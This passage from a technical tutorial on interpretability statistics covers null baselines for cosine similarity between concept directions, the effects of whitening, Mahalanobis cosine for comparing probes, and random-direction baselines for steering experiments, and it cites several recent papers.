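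Patrawala and colleagues point out that both nulls assume adjacent layers are independent, although each layer reads a stream that already contains the previous layer's update. Rejecting either null shows only that the two updates depend on each other, so the team scaled one layer's update up and down. They found that the next layer's opposition to it changed roughly in proportion.

### A z-score of 30

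Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used only the isotropic null in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They studied three models that each generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they computed one difference of means from 100 pairs of sentences ("a person is happy", "a person is sad") and another from 100 pairs of edited images, then took the cosine between them. They divided each cosine by 1/√d to get a z-score, and counted a cosine as above baseline if its z-score exceeded 2.

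The table gives some of their results for the middle layers. The last column, derived from the covariance-matched formula, gives the effective dimension at which the cosine would be exactly 2 standard deviations from zero. At any lower effective dimension, the cosine would fail their test.

| Model and concept | Cosine | Published z-score | Effective dimension needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR, colour | 0.60 | 39 | 11 |
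| UniAR, emotion | 0.47 | 30 | 18 |
| UniAR, age | 0.31 | 20 | 42 |
| Emu3.5, colour | 0.19 | 14 | 111 |
| UniAR, chaos | 0.14 | 9 | 204 |
| Liquid, depth | 0.08 | 4 | 625 |

The cosines for colour and emotion in UniAR would probably exceed chance in most models, but a cosine of 0.08 would do so only if variance were spread much more evenly across directions than it is in many language models. The formula is only a rough guide because text and images have different covariances. If they vary along different directions, the null distribution is narrower than either covariance suggests. It may be fairly narrow in UniAR, where the cosines for size, depth and left versus right were −0.02, 0.03 and −0.02. Three values this close to zero would be unlikely if cosines between unrelated directions had a standard deviation of 0.1.

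Measuring the score for unrelated concepts directly would need no new data. Each model has eight text directions and eight image directions, so one could compute the cosines of its 56 mismatched pairs, such as emotion in text with size in images.

Raw activations in UniAR had an average cosine of about 0.75 within text or images and 0.65 between them. Zeng and colleagues note that these figures don't affect the steering directions, which are differences of means. Besides comparing cosines, they steered images with text directions and text with image directions. In UniAR, text directions with higher cosines also steered images better, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but this relation was absent or slightly negative in the other two models.

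### How high a cosine can go

A null distribution shows how high the cosine between two unrelated directions can be by chance. Sampling noise also lowers the highest cosine we can expect for related directions, because two noisy estimates of the same direction have a cosine below 1.

Researchers measure the noise through split-half agreement, the average cosine between directions computed from random halves of the texts. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* averaged over 100 splits, each with seven topics in one half and eight in the other. All texts on a topic stayed in the same half so that the peculiarities of shared topics would not raise the agreement.

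To see how agreement limits a cosine, write an estimated direction as v + e, where v is the true direction and e is noise unrelated to it. The share of the squared length that comes from v is

g = |v|² / (|v|² + |e|²).

A direction from half the texts has twice the noise variance, so the expected agreement between two halves is r = |v|² / (|v|² + 2|e|²). Solving for g gives the Spearman–Brown formula, g = 2r/(1 + r). If two estimated directions A and B have independent noise, the expected cosine between them is

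observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(g_A g_B).

Even if the true directions are identical, the observed cosine should come to only about √(g_A g_B).

For most of Zeng and colleagues' directions, split-half agreement was at least 0.91, so noise would lower the cosine between two identical true directions only to about 0.95. The image directions for emotion and for left versus right in Emu3.5 and Liquid were less stable, with agreement of 0.45 to 0.84. In Emu3.5, the emotion directions from text and images had a cosine of 0.09. Noise cannot explain a cosine that low, because even with agreement of 0.45, identical true directions would have an expected cosine of 0.77. Correcting for noise raises the estimate only to about 0.12.

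The limit is much lower for some of the Yoruba data in *Concept Direction Reliability*. One model's sentiment direction had an agreement of 0.10. Its cosine with a direction whose agreement is 0.87 could reach only about 0.41, even if the two true directions were the same. A researcher who found a cosine of 0.3 might wrongly conclude that the model represents sentiment differently in the two languages. A probe at the same layer still classified sentiment with 0.625 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the instability doesn't mean that the information was missing.

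The cosine between two directions can exceed the limit if their errors are related. The same study compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts after machine translation into English and back. All fifteen cosines exceeded the limit. The two versions contained the same sentences, so whatever was unusual about that sample affected both directions.

High agreement also doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. In one model, the most reproducible "sentiment" direction in Yoruba had an agreement of 0.943, but its absolute cosine with a direction that separated long sentences from short ones was 0.997. The researchers excluded layers where this absolute cosine was 0.15 or more.

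Split-half agreement, r, also gives an upper estimate of how much a shared neutral set raises the cosine. The noise share q is 1 − g, which equals (1 − r)/(1 + r). When r is 0.91, q is about 0.05, so a shared neutral average would add at most about 0.02 to the cosine. To measure r correctly in that case, the researcher has to split the neutral texts as well.

### Projection scores

The projection of an activation h on a unit-length direction d has no natural zero or unit. If the activations over a set of reference texts have mean m and covariance S, their projections h · d have mean m · d and variance dᵀSd. Both depend on d, but neither shows whether d represents a concept.

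The activations in the earlier example have 4,096 coordinates, each with mean 3 and variance 1, so the mean activation has length 192. Its projection has a standard deviation of 192/64 = 3 across random directions, while the projections of different texts on any one direction have a standard deviation of 1. For a typical random direction, nearly all texts therefore score well above zero or nearly all score well below it. A positive score is evidence that the mean activation also has a positive projection on that direction.

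The unit is just as arbitrary. If the total variance stays at 4,096 but one component holds half of it and the others share the rest equally, projections have a standard deviation of 45 on that component and 0.7 on each of the others. A text that scores 10 above the mean is then unremarkable on the large component but 14 standard deviations out on any other.

Projections also scale with the length of the activations. If activations at one layer are twice as long as at another but otherwise distributed alike, their projections are twice as large. Zeng and colleagues found that activations for text tokens in Emu3.5 were about nineteen times as long as those for image tokens. A plot of raw projections across layers or token types may therefore mostly show differences in activation length.

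The standardised score corrects for the offset and the scale:

z = (h · d − m · d) / √(dᵀSd).

In the toy model from the first section, the difference of means points along the first coordinate, where the negatives have mean 1 and standard deviation √5. With the negatives as the reference, positive 1 scores 9 (z = 3.6) and positive 2 scores 3 (z = 0.9). The researcher should compute m and S at the same layer and token position as h, from texts that resemble the test texts in everything except the concept. If the reference texts are encyclopedia articles and the test texts are chat prompts, a high z may only reflect the chat format.

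Standardising does not help when lengths differ between texts at the same layer, because a longer activation tends to have a larger projection whatever its direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured lengths at the last token of the prompt and found that they were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. Dividing every activation by its length before projecting it would remove this variation, but it would also discard information if the model encoded concepts partly through length.

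They tested whether it does in seven models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using two datasets on sentiment, one on toxicity and one on truthfulness. On each dataset, they trained three linear probes: one on the raw activations, one on activations scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. The probes on scaled activations were nearly as accurate as those on raw ones at every layer, and the probes on length stayed near chance. For these concepts, at least, dividing by length loses almost no information that a linear probe can use. Length does affect how well the models predict text, however. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly while holding length fixed, the models predicted ordinary text much worse. Allowing activations to grow by 20 per cent reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8.

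Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5, but a single one can score far from that, so 0.5 is not a safe baseline even though AUROC does not depend on offset or scale. Suppose that one component accounts for half the variance, and that positives and negatives differ by 2 standard deviations along it, perhaps because the positives are longer texts. Nearly all covariance-matched random directions will align strongly with that component, either positively or negatively. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance, about half of these directions will have an AUROC near 0.92 and the other half near 0.08. The invented team's transfer score of 0.93 would be unremarkable in such a model.

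### A band of unrelated concepts

Random vectors match the overall spread of activations. Directions for real but unrelated concepts can also reflect how a particular method turns texts into directions.

In 2025, Lindsey tested whether Claude models can control their internal states. Lindsey asked the model to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, and measured how strongly the word's direction appeared in the activations. A 2026 replication extended this to 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. To get a direction for each word, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the word, recorded the activation just before the response, and subtracted the average for all the other words. They took the cosine between this direction and the residual stream at every layer, averaged over the tokens of the sentence.

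Lindsey compared these cosines with zero. Zero is a doubtful baseline because one of the two vectors compared is a raw activation, which still contains the mean shared by all activations. If that mean has a positive cosine with a word's direction, the word will seem present in every text. The replicators instead plotted a grey band showing a 95 per cent interval for the cosines of unrelated words such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope". In all 14 models, the cosine rose above the band when the model was told to think about the word. When the model was told not to think about it, the cosine stayed near the band, though often slightly above zero.

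The band strengthens the claim that the instruction changes how the models represent the particular word. It doesn't show that the models monitor their own thoughts, and the replicators suspect a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks the coming sentence as worth attending to. Gemma 3's activations have a few extremely large coordinates, and its raw cosines were too noisy to interpret until the replicators subtracted an average activation.

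A band that covers 95 per cent of single unrelated words is the right comparison for a single word. A band for the average of many unrelated words is much narrower, and is suitable only for a curve averaged over about as many words.

### From a null to a p-value

To test against any of these nulls, the researcher first decides what structure the null should preserve. A high score is stronger evidence that two directions are related when the null preserves more of the irrelevant structure.

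| Null | What it preserves | What a score above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Number of dimensions | Chance in an even space |
| Covariance-matched | Variances and correlations of the activations | Alignment due to a few high-variance directions |
| Mismatched pairs | The actual vectors on both sides | Anything common to all vectors in each set |
| Unrelated concepts | The recipe for making directions | Effects of the recipe, such as a shared neutral set |

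The choice of chance baseline can decide the result. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared the six leading directions of variation in models from different families and found an overlap of 0.698. When the researchers shuffled the words, the null overlap was only 0.025, which made the sharing look very large. They then kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction. The null overlap rose to 0.636, leaving an excess of 0.063, about 9 per cent of the original overlap. That excess is still well above zero (95 per cent interval 0.056 to 0.070), but it supports a much weaker claim about how much the models share.

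Mismatching pairs in the existing data is an easy way to build a null. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) computes the cosine between a word's direction and the direction for the images it names, averaged over 200 words. It gets a null by reassigning the words to other image classes. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether changing an attribute, such as the number of objects, moves activations in a consistent direction. Its baseline uses random pairs from the same images, without the matching that isolates the attribute.

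Next, the researcher draws B directions from the null and computes the score of each one in exactly the same way as the real score. Scores at least as extreme as the real one are exceedances. If negative cosines would also have counted as a finding, the comparison should ignore the sign. The p-value is

p = (1 + exceedances) / (B + 1).

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real score. If the null is true, the real score is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. Without the extra 1, a researcher who drew ten directions and found that none exceeded the real score would report a p-value of 0.

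The formula also limits how small p can be. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept direction with ten random ones, for 472 combinations of concept and model. It notes that the smallest possible p-value for one combination was 1/11, or about 0.09. No single combination could have reached 0.05, even if the concept direction scored far above all ten random ones. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and 0.001 takes at least 999. For cosines and projections, draws from a normal distribution take very little compute, so there is little reason to use fewer than a few thousand.

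If the invented team held one of its two directions fixed and drew 999 covariance-matched random directions to compare with it, the p-value would depend mostly on how much of the variance lies along the fixed direction. If a tenth of the variance does, about 160 of the random directions would match the team's cosine of 0.45, and p would be about 0.16. If only a hundredth does, probably none would match it, and p would be 0.001.

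If the real result came from a search, the null has to include the same search. Researchers often compute a cosine at every layer and report the highest. If a model had 32 independent layers, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing the threshold, at least one would pass in 81 per cent of cases. Layers are not independent, since each one adds to the same residual stream, so the true figure is lower and hard to derive. It is easier to repeat the search. For each draw, the researcher computes a direction at all 32 layers from the same shuffled labels or the same unrelated concept, keeps the highest cosine, and compares the real maximum with these maxima. A search over token positions, prompts or probe settings has to be repeated in the same way.

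The alternative is to search on separate data. *Concept Direction Reliability* used ten topics to select a layer and fifteen others to evaluate it, so the selection could not inflate the final figures. When the replication of Lindsey's experiment compared peaks across models, it searched the same 19 relative depths in each model, so deeper models had no extra chances of a high value. This makes the models comparable, but each peak still needs to be compared with a null distribution of peaks taken over the same 19 depths.

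Some null distributions preserve more than the covariance. Randomly flipping the sign of each positive–negative difference before averaging also preserves the particular texts, and a template-matched null also preserves the prompt wording. The invented team needs a template-matched null because random draws contain no role-play instruction. If both of the team's directions reflect that instruction, this alone could produce a p-value of 0.001 against random draws.

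## Corrections to the cosine, and what they can break

A null distribution gives researchers a standard for judging a cosine without changing its value. They can also correct the cosine itself by removing the shared mean or evening out the variance before comparing two vectors. The mildest corrections only shift or stretch the score. Whitening, the strongest correction, gives every direction the same variance and can make related, unrelated and even opposite vectors perpendicular.

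### One pair of texts, seven cosines

A toy layer has activations with four coordinates. The first is 6 or −6. The second and third form one of the pairs (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) or (−3, −1). The fourth is 6 or 8. All sixteen combinations are equally common, so the mean activation m is (0, 0, 0, 7), and the variances along the four principal components are 36, 8, 2 and 1. Text A has the activation (6, 3, 1, 8) and text B has (6, 1, 3, 6).

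| Correction | Cosine of A and B | Average of random pairs | Standard deviation of random pairs | A and B above average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Subtract the random-pair baseline | 0.44 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Rescale by the baseline | 0.89 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.1 |
| Subtract the mean activation | 0.87 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Subtract the mean, remove the largest component | 0.45 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
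| Subtract the mean, standardise coordinates | 0.30 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Whiten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first three corrections change the cosine of A and B a lot, but they don't change how it compares with the cosines of random pairs. They therefore add almost nothing for a researcher who already compares the cosine with the right null. The last three change how much each component counts, which also changes how A and B compare with random pairs.

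### Removing the shared mean

Let β be the average cosine of random pairs at a layer. Subtracting β from every score moves the average score of random pairs to 0 without changing the order or spread of the scores. It also lowers the maximum score, which two identical activations get, from 1 to 1 − β. This maximum is 0.49 in the toy layer and would be 0.01 in a layer where β is 0.99, so the corrected scores of different layers aren't comparable.

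Rescaling to (cosine − β)/(1 − β) puts identical activations back at 1. Park and colleagues used this formula in a study of whether a question that mixes two languages lies closer to its version in one language or in the other. They measured this by subtracting one cosine from the other. The baseline cancels in that subtraction, so the rescaling only divides the difference by 1 − β. When β is close to 1, this greatly magnifies tiny differences, so they plotted the raw values when they compared layers.

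Rescaling magnifies errors in β in the same way. A cosine of 0.995 rescales to 0.5 if β is 0.990 and to 0.375 if β is 0.992.

The rescaled score approximates the cosine after subtracting the mean activation. If all activations have about the same length L, then β ≈ |m|²/L² and 1 − β ≈ tr S/L². The cosine of two texts with deviations a and b from the mean is about (|m|² + a · b)/L², which gives

(cosine − β)/(1 − β) ≈ a · b / tr S,

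roughly the cosine of a and b. In the toy layer the two figures are 0.89 and 0.87. Subtracting the mean directly is more accurate and doesn't involve dividing by a number close to 0, so it is the better choice when the activations are available. Neither method does anything about variance concentrated in a few directions.

Subtracting a mean can also inflate cosines. The mean m has already cancelled out of a difference of means, so subtracting it adds −m to every difference. For example, the differences (6, 3, 1, 1) and (6, 1, 3, −1) have a cosine of 0.87. Subtracting m = (0, 0, 0, 7) from both raises it to 0.95.

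Subtracting the average of k concepts' mean activations from each of those means creates a different problem, because the resulting vectors v₁ to v_k sum to zero. If they have equal length, expanding |v₁ + … + v_k|² = 0 shows that their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(k − 1). Whatever the concepts are, two always have a cosine of −1, and three with vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −0.5.

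### Oversized coordinates and large components

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean, then divides by its standard deviation. This corrects for oversized coordinates, as it did in Reblitz-Richardson's Qwen2.5-7B data, but not for variance shared by several correlated coordinates. In the toy layer, the second and third coordinates both have variance 1 after standardising, but their sum still varies four times as much as their difference.

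Removing the largest principal components also works for correlated coordinates, because a component can combine many of them. But a removed component may carry the concept. A and B have the same value on the toy layer's largest component, and removing it cuts their cosine from 0.87 to 0.45. The lower figure is better if that component reflects text length, but if it reflects the concept, the correction has removed evidence that A and B are similar. Parupudi's deletions helped in some models and did slight harm in others. Researchers can choose how many components to remove, so they should decide before seeing the cosine.

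### Whitening

Whitening replaces each activation x with

z = S^(−1/2)(x − m),

which means measuring x − m along every principal component and dividing each measurement by that component's standard deviation. All directions then have variance 1 and the effective dimension equals the full dimension d. For noise directions computed from whitened activations, the isotropic null is therefore correct.

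The drawback of whitening is that a component with almost no variance counts as much as the largest. A and B agree on the two largest components, which hold 44 of the 47 units of variance, and disagree on the two smallest. After whitening, the two agreements and two disagreements cancel, so the cosine is 0. This is not a truer measure of similarity than the unwhitened 0.87. Which figure is more informative depends on which components the model uses for the concept, and whitening weights all components equally whether or not the model uses them.

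Whitening also requires a good estimate of S, which has more than eight million distinct entries when d is 4,096. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, S has no inverse, and the researcher has to add a correction whose size affects the smallest components most.

### Are hierarchical concepts perpendicular?

The main warning about whitening comes from a dispute over a model's output vocabulary. A language model stores one unembedding vector for each token, and its dot product with the final activation gives the token's score as the next word. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) whitened the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

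The researchers define the direction for "animal" as one where moving the final activation along it makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. The animal vector should then be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors, and also to the mammal vector minus the animal vector. The theory requires an inner product (a rule for computing dot products) that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, and the researchers approximate it by whitening.

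They tested the prediction on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to 0, as predicted. It was not close to 0 when their only correction was to subtract the mean. They also represented a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, a solid with one corner for each alternative.

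Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening produces these patterns almost regardless of the input. When they ran the original code on words for emotions, joy words looked about as perpendicular to sadness as the animal hierarchy had. They got the same right angles and polytopes from five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred random objects, and also from a random, untrained set of unembedding vectors.

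Their proof covers the case where the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Write k linearly independent token vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Leaving the mean aside, their covariance is C = XᵀX/k, and whitening turns X into Y = XC^(−1/2), with the inverse taken within the space that the vectors span. The dot products between whitened vectors are the entries of

YYᵀ = XC⁻¹Xᵀ = kI,

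where I is the identity matrix. Every pair of different tokens has a dot product of 0, and nothing about the original vectors matters except their independence. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 become perpendicular, and so do two with a cosine of −0.99. (Subtracting the mean first changes the whitened cosine from 0 to −1/(k − 1), which is negligible for a large vocabulary.)

Once all tokens are perpendicular, any invented hierarchy satisfies the predictions. Golechha and colleagues use six tokens, a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and make a the only "lant". Let each category's vector be the average of its tokens' vectors, scaled to length 1. Then

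blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 1/3,

so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0. The critique writes the blegg vector as a sum instead of an average, for which this particular relation fails, but the argument works with averages.

Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. For such models, Golechha and colleagues argue that vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular by default. Whitening guarantees this only on average. It makes the mean squared cosine between tokens about 1/d, which for 2,048 dimensions means a typical cosine of 0.022, but some pairs can still have much larger cosines. If every token had a cosine of 0.5 with a hundred related tokens, those pairs would account for only a fifth of the total squared cosine. Related words can therefore remain clustered after whitening, and whether they do has to be tested.

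The emotion experiment is weaker than it first appears. It plots joy words in the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, so it doesn't measure the cosine between joy and sadness. The theory being criticized wouldn't predict a negative cosine anyway, since joy and sadness are both emotions and their vectors should share the emotion component. The results from nonsense categories and untrained vectors are harder to dismiss.

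The version that Park, Choe and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has three controls that bear on the objection. In one, a randomly chosen category takes the place of the parent, and the cosine is far from 0. Part of this gap is built in, because for two perpendicular vectors u and v of equal length,

cos(u − v, v) = −|v|² / (√2 |v|²) ≈ −0.71.

The control still rules out the simplest version of the objection. If parents and children were merely perpendicular, like random vectors, they would also score around −0.71.

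Another control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which destroys the meaning of every category but keeps each child's words inside its parent's list. The cosine stayed close to 0. Park, Choe and colleagues explain this with almost the same algebra as the blegg example. When the parent's average includes all of the child's words, the dot product of the two averages equals the parent's squared length. The original test therefore could not distinguish a semantic hierarchy from overlapping word lists.

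To break the overlap, they estimated each category's vector from its own random 70 per cent of the words. The real vectors still gave cosines close to 0, while the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. That difference is evidence for the theory, though its size depends on how many words the child has relative to its parent. For shuffled vectors, the averaging argument predicts a cosine of about −0.24 if the child has half as many words as its parent, and −0.10 if it has a tenth as many. When the subcategories together cover a category and the vectors are plain averages, the parent's dot products with child minus parent, weighted by the size of the child, average to zero by construction, so the theory gains support only from how close each child's dot product is to zero.

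Two other results don't depend on right angles. Words held out when a category's vector was estimated still had the projection expected of members, but not after shuffling. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, and this similarity also disappeared after shuffling. These results show that the vocabulary encodes the categories. The polytopes add little evidence, because a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form the corners of a solid. Park, Choe and colleagues point out that their whitening applies only to the final layer, so their results don't justify using the same transformation on activations inside the model.

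### A test across languages

If the whitened geometry reflects meaning, whitening might help translate concept directions from one language to another. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this in 17 models and four language pairs. The plain method finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's, applies it to a concept direction, and takes the cosine between the result and the direction extracted in the target language. The whitened method does the same after whitening each language's vectors by the covariance of that language's own unembedding vectors.

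The control uses fake covariances with the real eigenvalues but random principal components. Whitening with these changes the variances just as much, but in directions unrelated to the model.

| Whitening | Comparisons won against plain rotation | Average gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real covariance | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random components, real eigenvalues | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The real components had no detectable advantage over random ones (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to the damping of high-variance directions, but the gain was only 0.001. The experiment doesn't refute the Gemma results, which concern a single language and a different prediction. The same random-component control would be useful in any study that claims whitening reveals structure.

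The same paper ranks directions by the variance of the unembedding vectors along them, highest first, and takes as many as are needed to reach half of a concept direction's squared length. These held 93 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors. Concepts in these models thus lie disproportionately along directions of low variance, although Llama-3.2-3B showed almost no such gap. Corrections that emphasise low-variance directions therefore need care, because they may bring out real concepts as well as noise.

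### A cosine for comparing probes

Whitening acts differently on probe weights than on activations. A probe's score is the dot product w · x. If whitening divides x by a component's standard deviation, the weight for that component has to be multiplied by it, or the score changes. The whitened probe is therefore S^(1/2)w, and the cosine between two whitened probes u and v is

cos_S(u, v) = uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu · vᵀSv).

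This is the Mahalanobis cosine, where S is the covariance of the test-data activations, computed over both classes together. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains that the better-known Mahalanobis distance uses S⁻¹ because it measures distances between data points.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same texts, because its numerator uᵀSv is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Probe weights are noisiest along directions in which the texts hardly vary, and weights along those directions have hardly any effect on the Mahalanobis cosine. For the two directions in the first section's eight-text example, the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.85 and the plain cosine is 0.78.

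Ying and colleagues introduced the measure to language-model probing in their study of truth datasets. They trained a probe on one dataset, measured its AUROC on another, and compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the second dataset. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine. The follow-up repeated the analysis with other layers, models and subjects, computing the cosines on half of each test dataset and measuring AUROC on the other half. The Mahalanobis cosine reached an R² of at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, five of which appear here.

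| Model and data | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

Ying and colleagues also used only the variances of the individual coordinates, which is the probe equivalent of standardising. The R² fell to 0.438 on the truth datasets and 0.002 on the general language tasks. Much of the information is evidently in the correlations between coordinates.

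### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the class means in the test data and Σ the covariance within the classes. A probe's signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class:

SNR = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw).

Suppose that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative is then also normal, with mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which gives the binormal formula,

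AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In the eight-text example, the difference of means has an SNR of 5/√5, or 2.24. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.94, which matches the measured value.

With equally large classes, S = Σ + δδᵀ/4. Substituting this into the Mahalanobis cosine between a transferred probe and the best possible probe for the test data gives a formula in two quantities, the SNR of each. When the best probe's SNR is very large, the formula simplifies to

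cos_S ≈ SNR / √(4 + SNR²).

Both the AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine rise steeply with SNR at first and then level off. Because they level off in similar ways, plotting the AUROC against the cosine gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π ≈ 0.564 at the centre.

| SNR | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Line: 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
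| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

The line fails only near the top, where the AUROC can't go above 1.

The algebra also makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. A reference probe with a very large SNR gives nearly the same score to all positives and nearly the same score to all negatives, so its score is practically the label. The Mahalanobis cosine then equals the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels. In the follow-up, the best probe's SNR was above 20 on every dataset, well inside this range. Computing the cosine is therefore close to testing the transferred probe on one half of the labelled data and predicting how it will do on the other half. A researcher who has those labels could compute the AUROC directly, so the Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining why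 plain cosines between probes mislead than for avoiding testing.

### Where it fails

Four conditions weaken the relation. Ying and colleagues demonstrated the first two below on real activations and the other two in simulations.

| Condition | R² | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means as the reference direction | 0.79 | It can be far from the best possible probe |
| Within-class covariance Σ in place of S | 0.83 | The cosine no longer levels off as SNR grows, while the AUROC does |
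| Unequal classes, with positives as rare as 0.4% | 0.84 | The slope becomes steeper as one class gets rarer |
| Classes that even the best probe separates poorly | 0.67 | Each dataset has a different slope |

The difference of means is a particular problem because it is so common in work on concept directions. It is in the same space as the activations, so whitening it means dividing by the standard deviations, as for an activation. The probe formula instead gives the correlation between its projection scores and another direction's, which may be worth knowing but no longer predicts transfer well. Rare classes matter for practical detectors because most of a model's answers in ordinary use aren't deceptive.

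Even where the relation holds, it concerns only whether a probe transfers. If the invented team's deception probe scores 0.93 on the sycophancy data, its Mahalanobis cosine with a probe trained on those data should be about 0.72. That looks more impressive than the plain cosine of 0.45, but two probes that respond only to the role-play instruction would also rank the texts the same way, and their scores would be just as strongly correlated.

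## Random directions as a baseline for steering

Steering experiments need a chance baseline, just as cosine similarities do. Adding a large enough vector changes a model's output regardless of the vector's direction. If a researcher adds a vector and the model becomes less sycophantic, they still have to show that other vectors would not have had the same effect. Researchers usually test this by repeating the experiment with isotropic random vectors of the same length. If the steering vector has a larger effect than all of them, the researcher concludes that the effect is specific to the concept.

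This control is easy to beat. Isotropic random directions are nearly perpendicular to the steering direction, so none of them resembles it. They also lie almost entirely where activations barely vary, and changes there may have little effect on the model's output. In 4,096 dimensions, the ten largest principal components account on average for only 10/4,096, or 0.24 per cent, of a random direction's squared length, even if they hold most of the variance.

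### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

In a 2024 research post, Stefan Heimersheim moved activations of GPT-2 small along various directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. He used KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. He expected the probabilities to change sooner when he moved activations along directions the model uses as features. To approximate such directions, he moved each activation towards another real activation.

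Isotropic directions had so little effect that he rejected them as a baseline. He instead moved each activation towards random points with the mean and covariance of real activations. The model still reacted sooner to movement towards real activations.

This baseline was flawed because both kinds of direction had the form x_target − x_base, where x_base is the original activation, so moving along them removed the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced them with differences between two independent draws, x₁ − x₂. The shared mean cancels and the covariance is 2S, where S is the covariance of a single draw, so the random differences serve as a covariance-matched null. They tested this baseline on about two million tokens at layer 6.

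Among directions of equal length, those containing −x_base changed the output more than those without it. Without that component, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random ones. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he had become less confident in its result.

The new baseline also changed the assessment of sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. Earlier work had found that the approximation error changed the model's predictions much more than an isotropic random step of the same length, and had called such errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced that result, but found that the errors had about the same effect as covariance-matched steps at layer 6. In a longer account of the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) reports that the errors had more effect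 than the new baseline at some layers and less at others.

The corrected baseline may not be an entirely fair comparison for these errors either, because the errors depend on the activation being modified and covariance-matched steps don't. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector.

The choice of random baseline also changed the conclusions about learned features. Every type of feature direction that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic random directions. Some had more effect than covariance-matched random directions and others had less, depending on the type of autoencoder and the number of features it used at once.

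### Matching the effect on neutral text

Adding a vector along a direction that strongly affects later layers can badly disrupt the output, while adding a vector of the same length in another direction does almost nothing. The steering direction may therefore beat random directions simply because it disturbs the model more.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) addressed this by matching directions on KL divergence. They steered with each direction on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study and adjusted its coefficient until the average divergence over 16 tokens was between 0.09 and 0.11. They then measured its effect on the behaviour.

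For a small coefficient c, the divergence κ and the change in a behaviour score s are approximately

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c(v · g),

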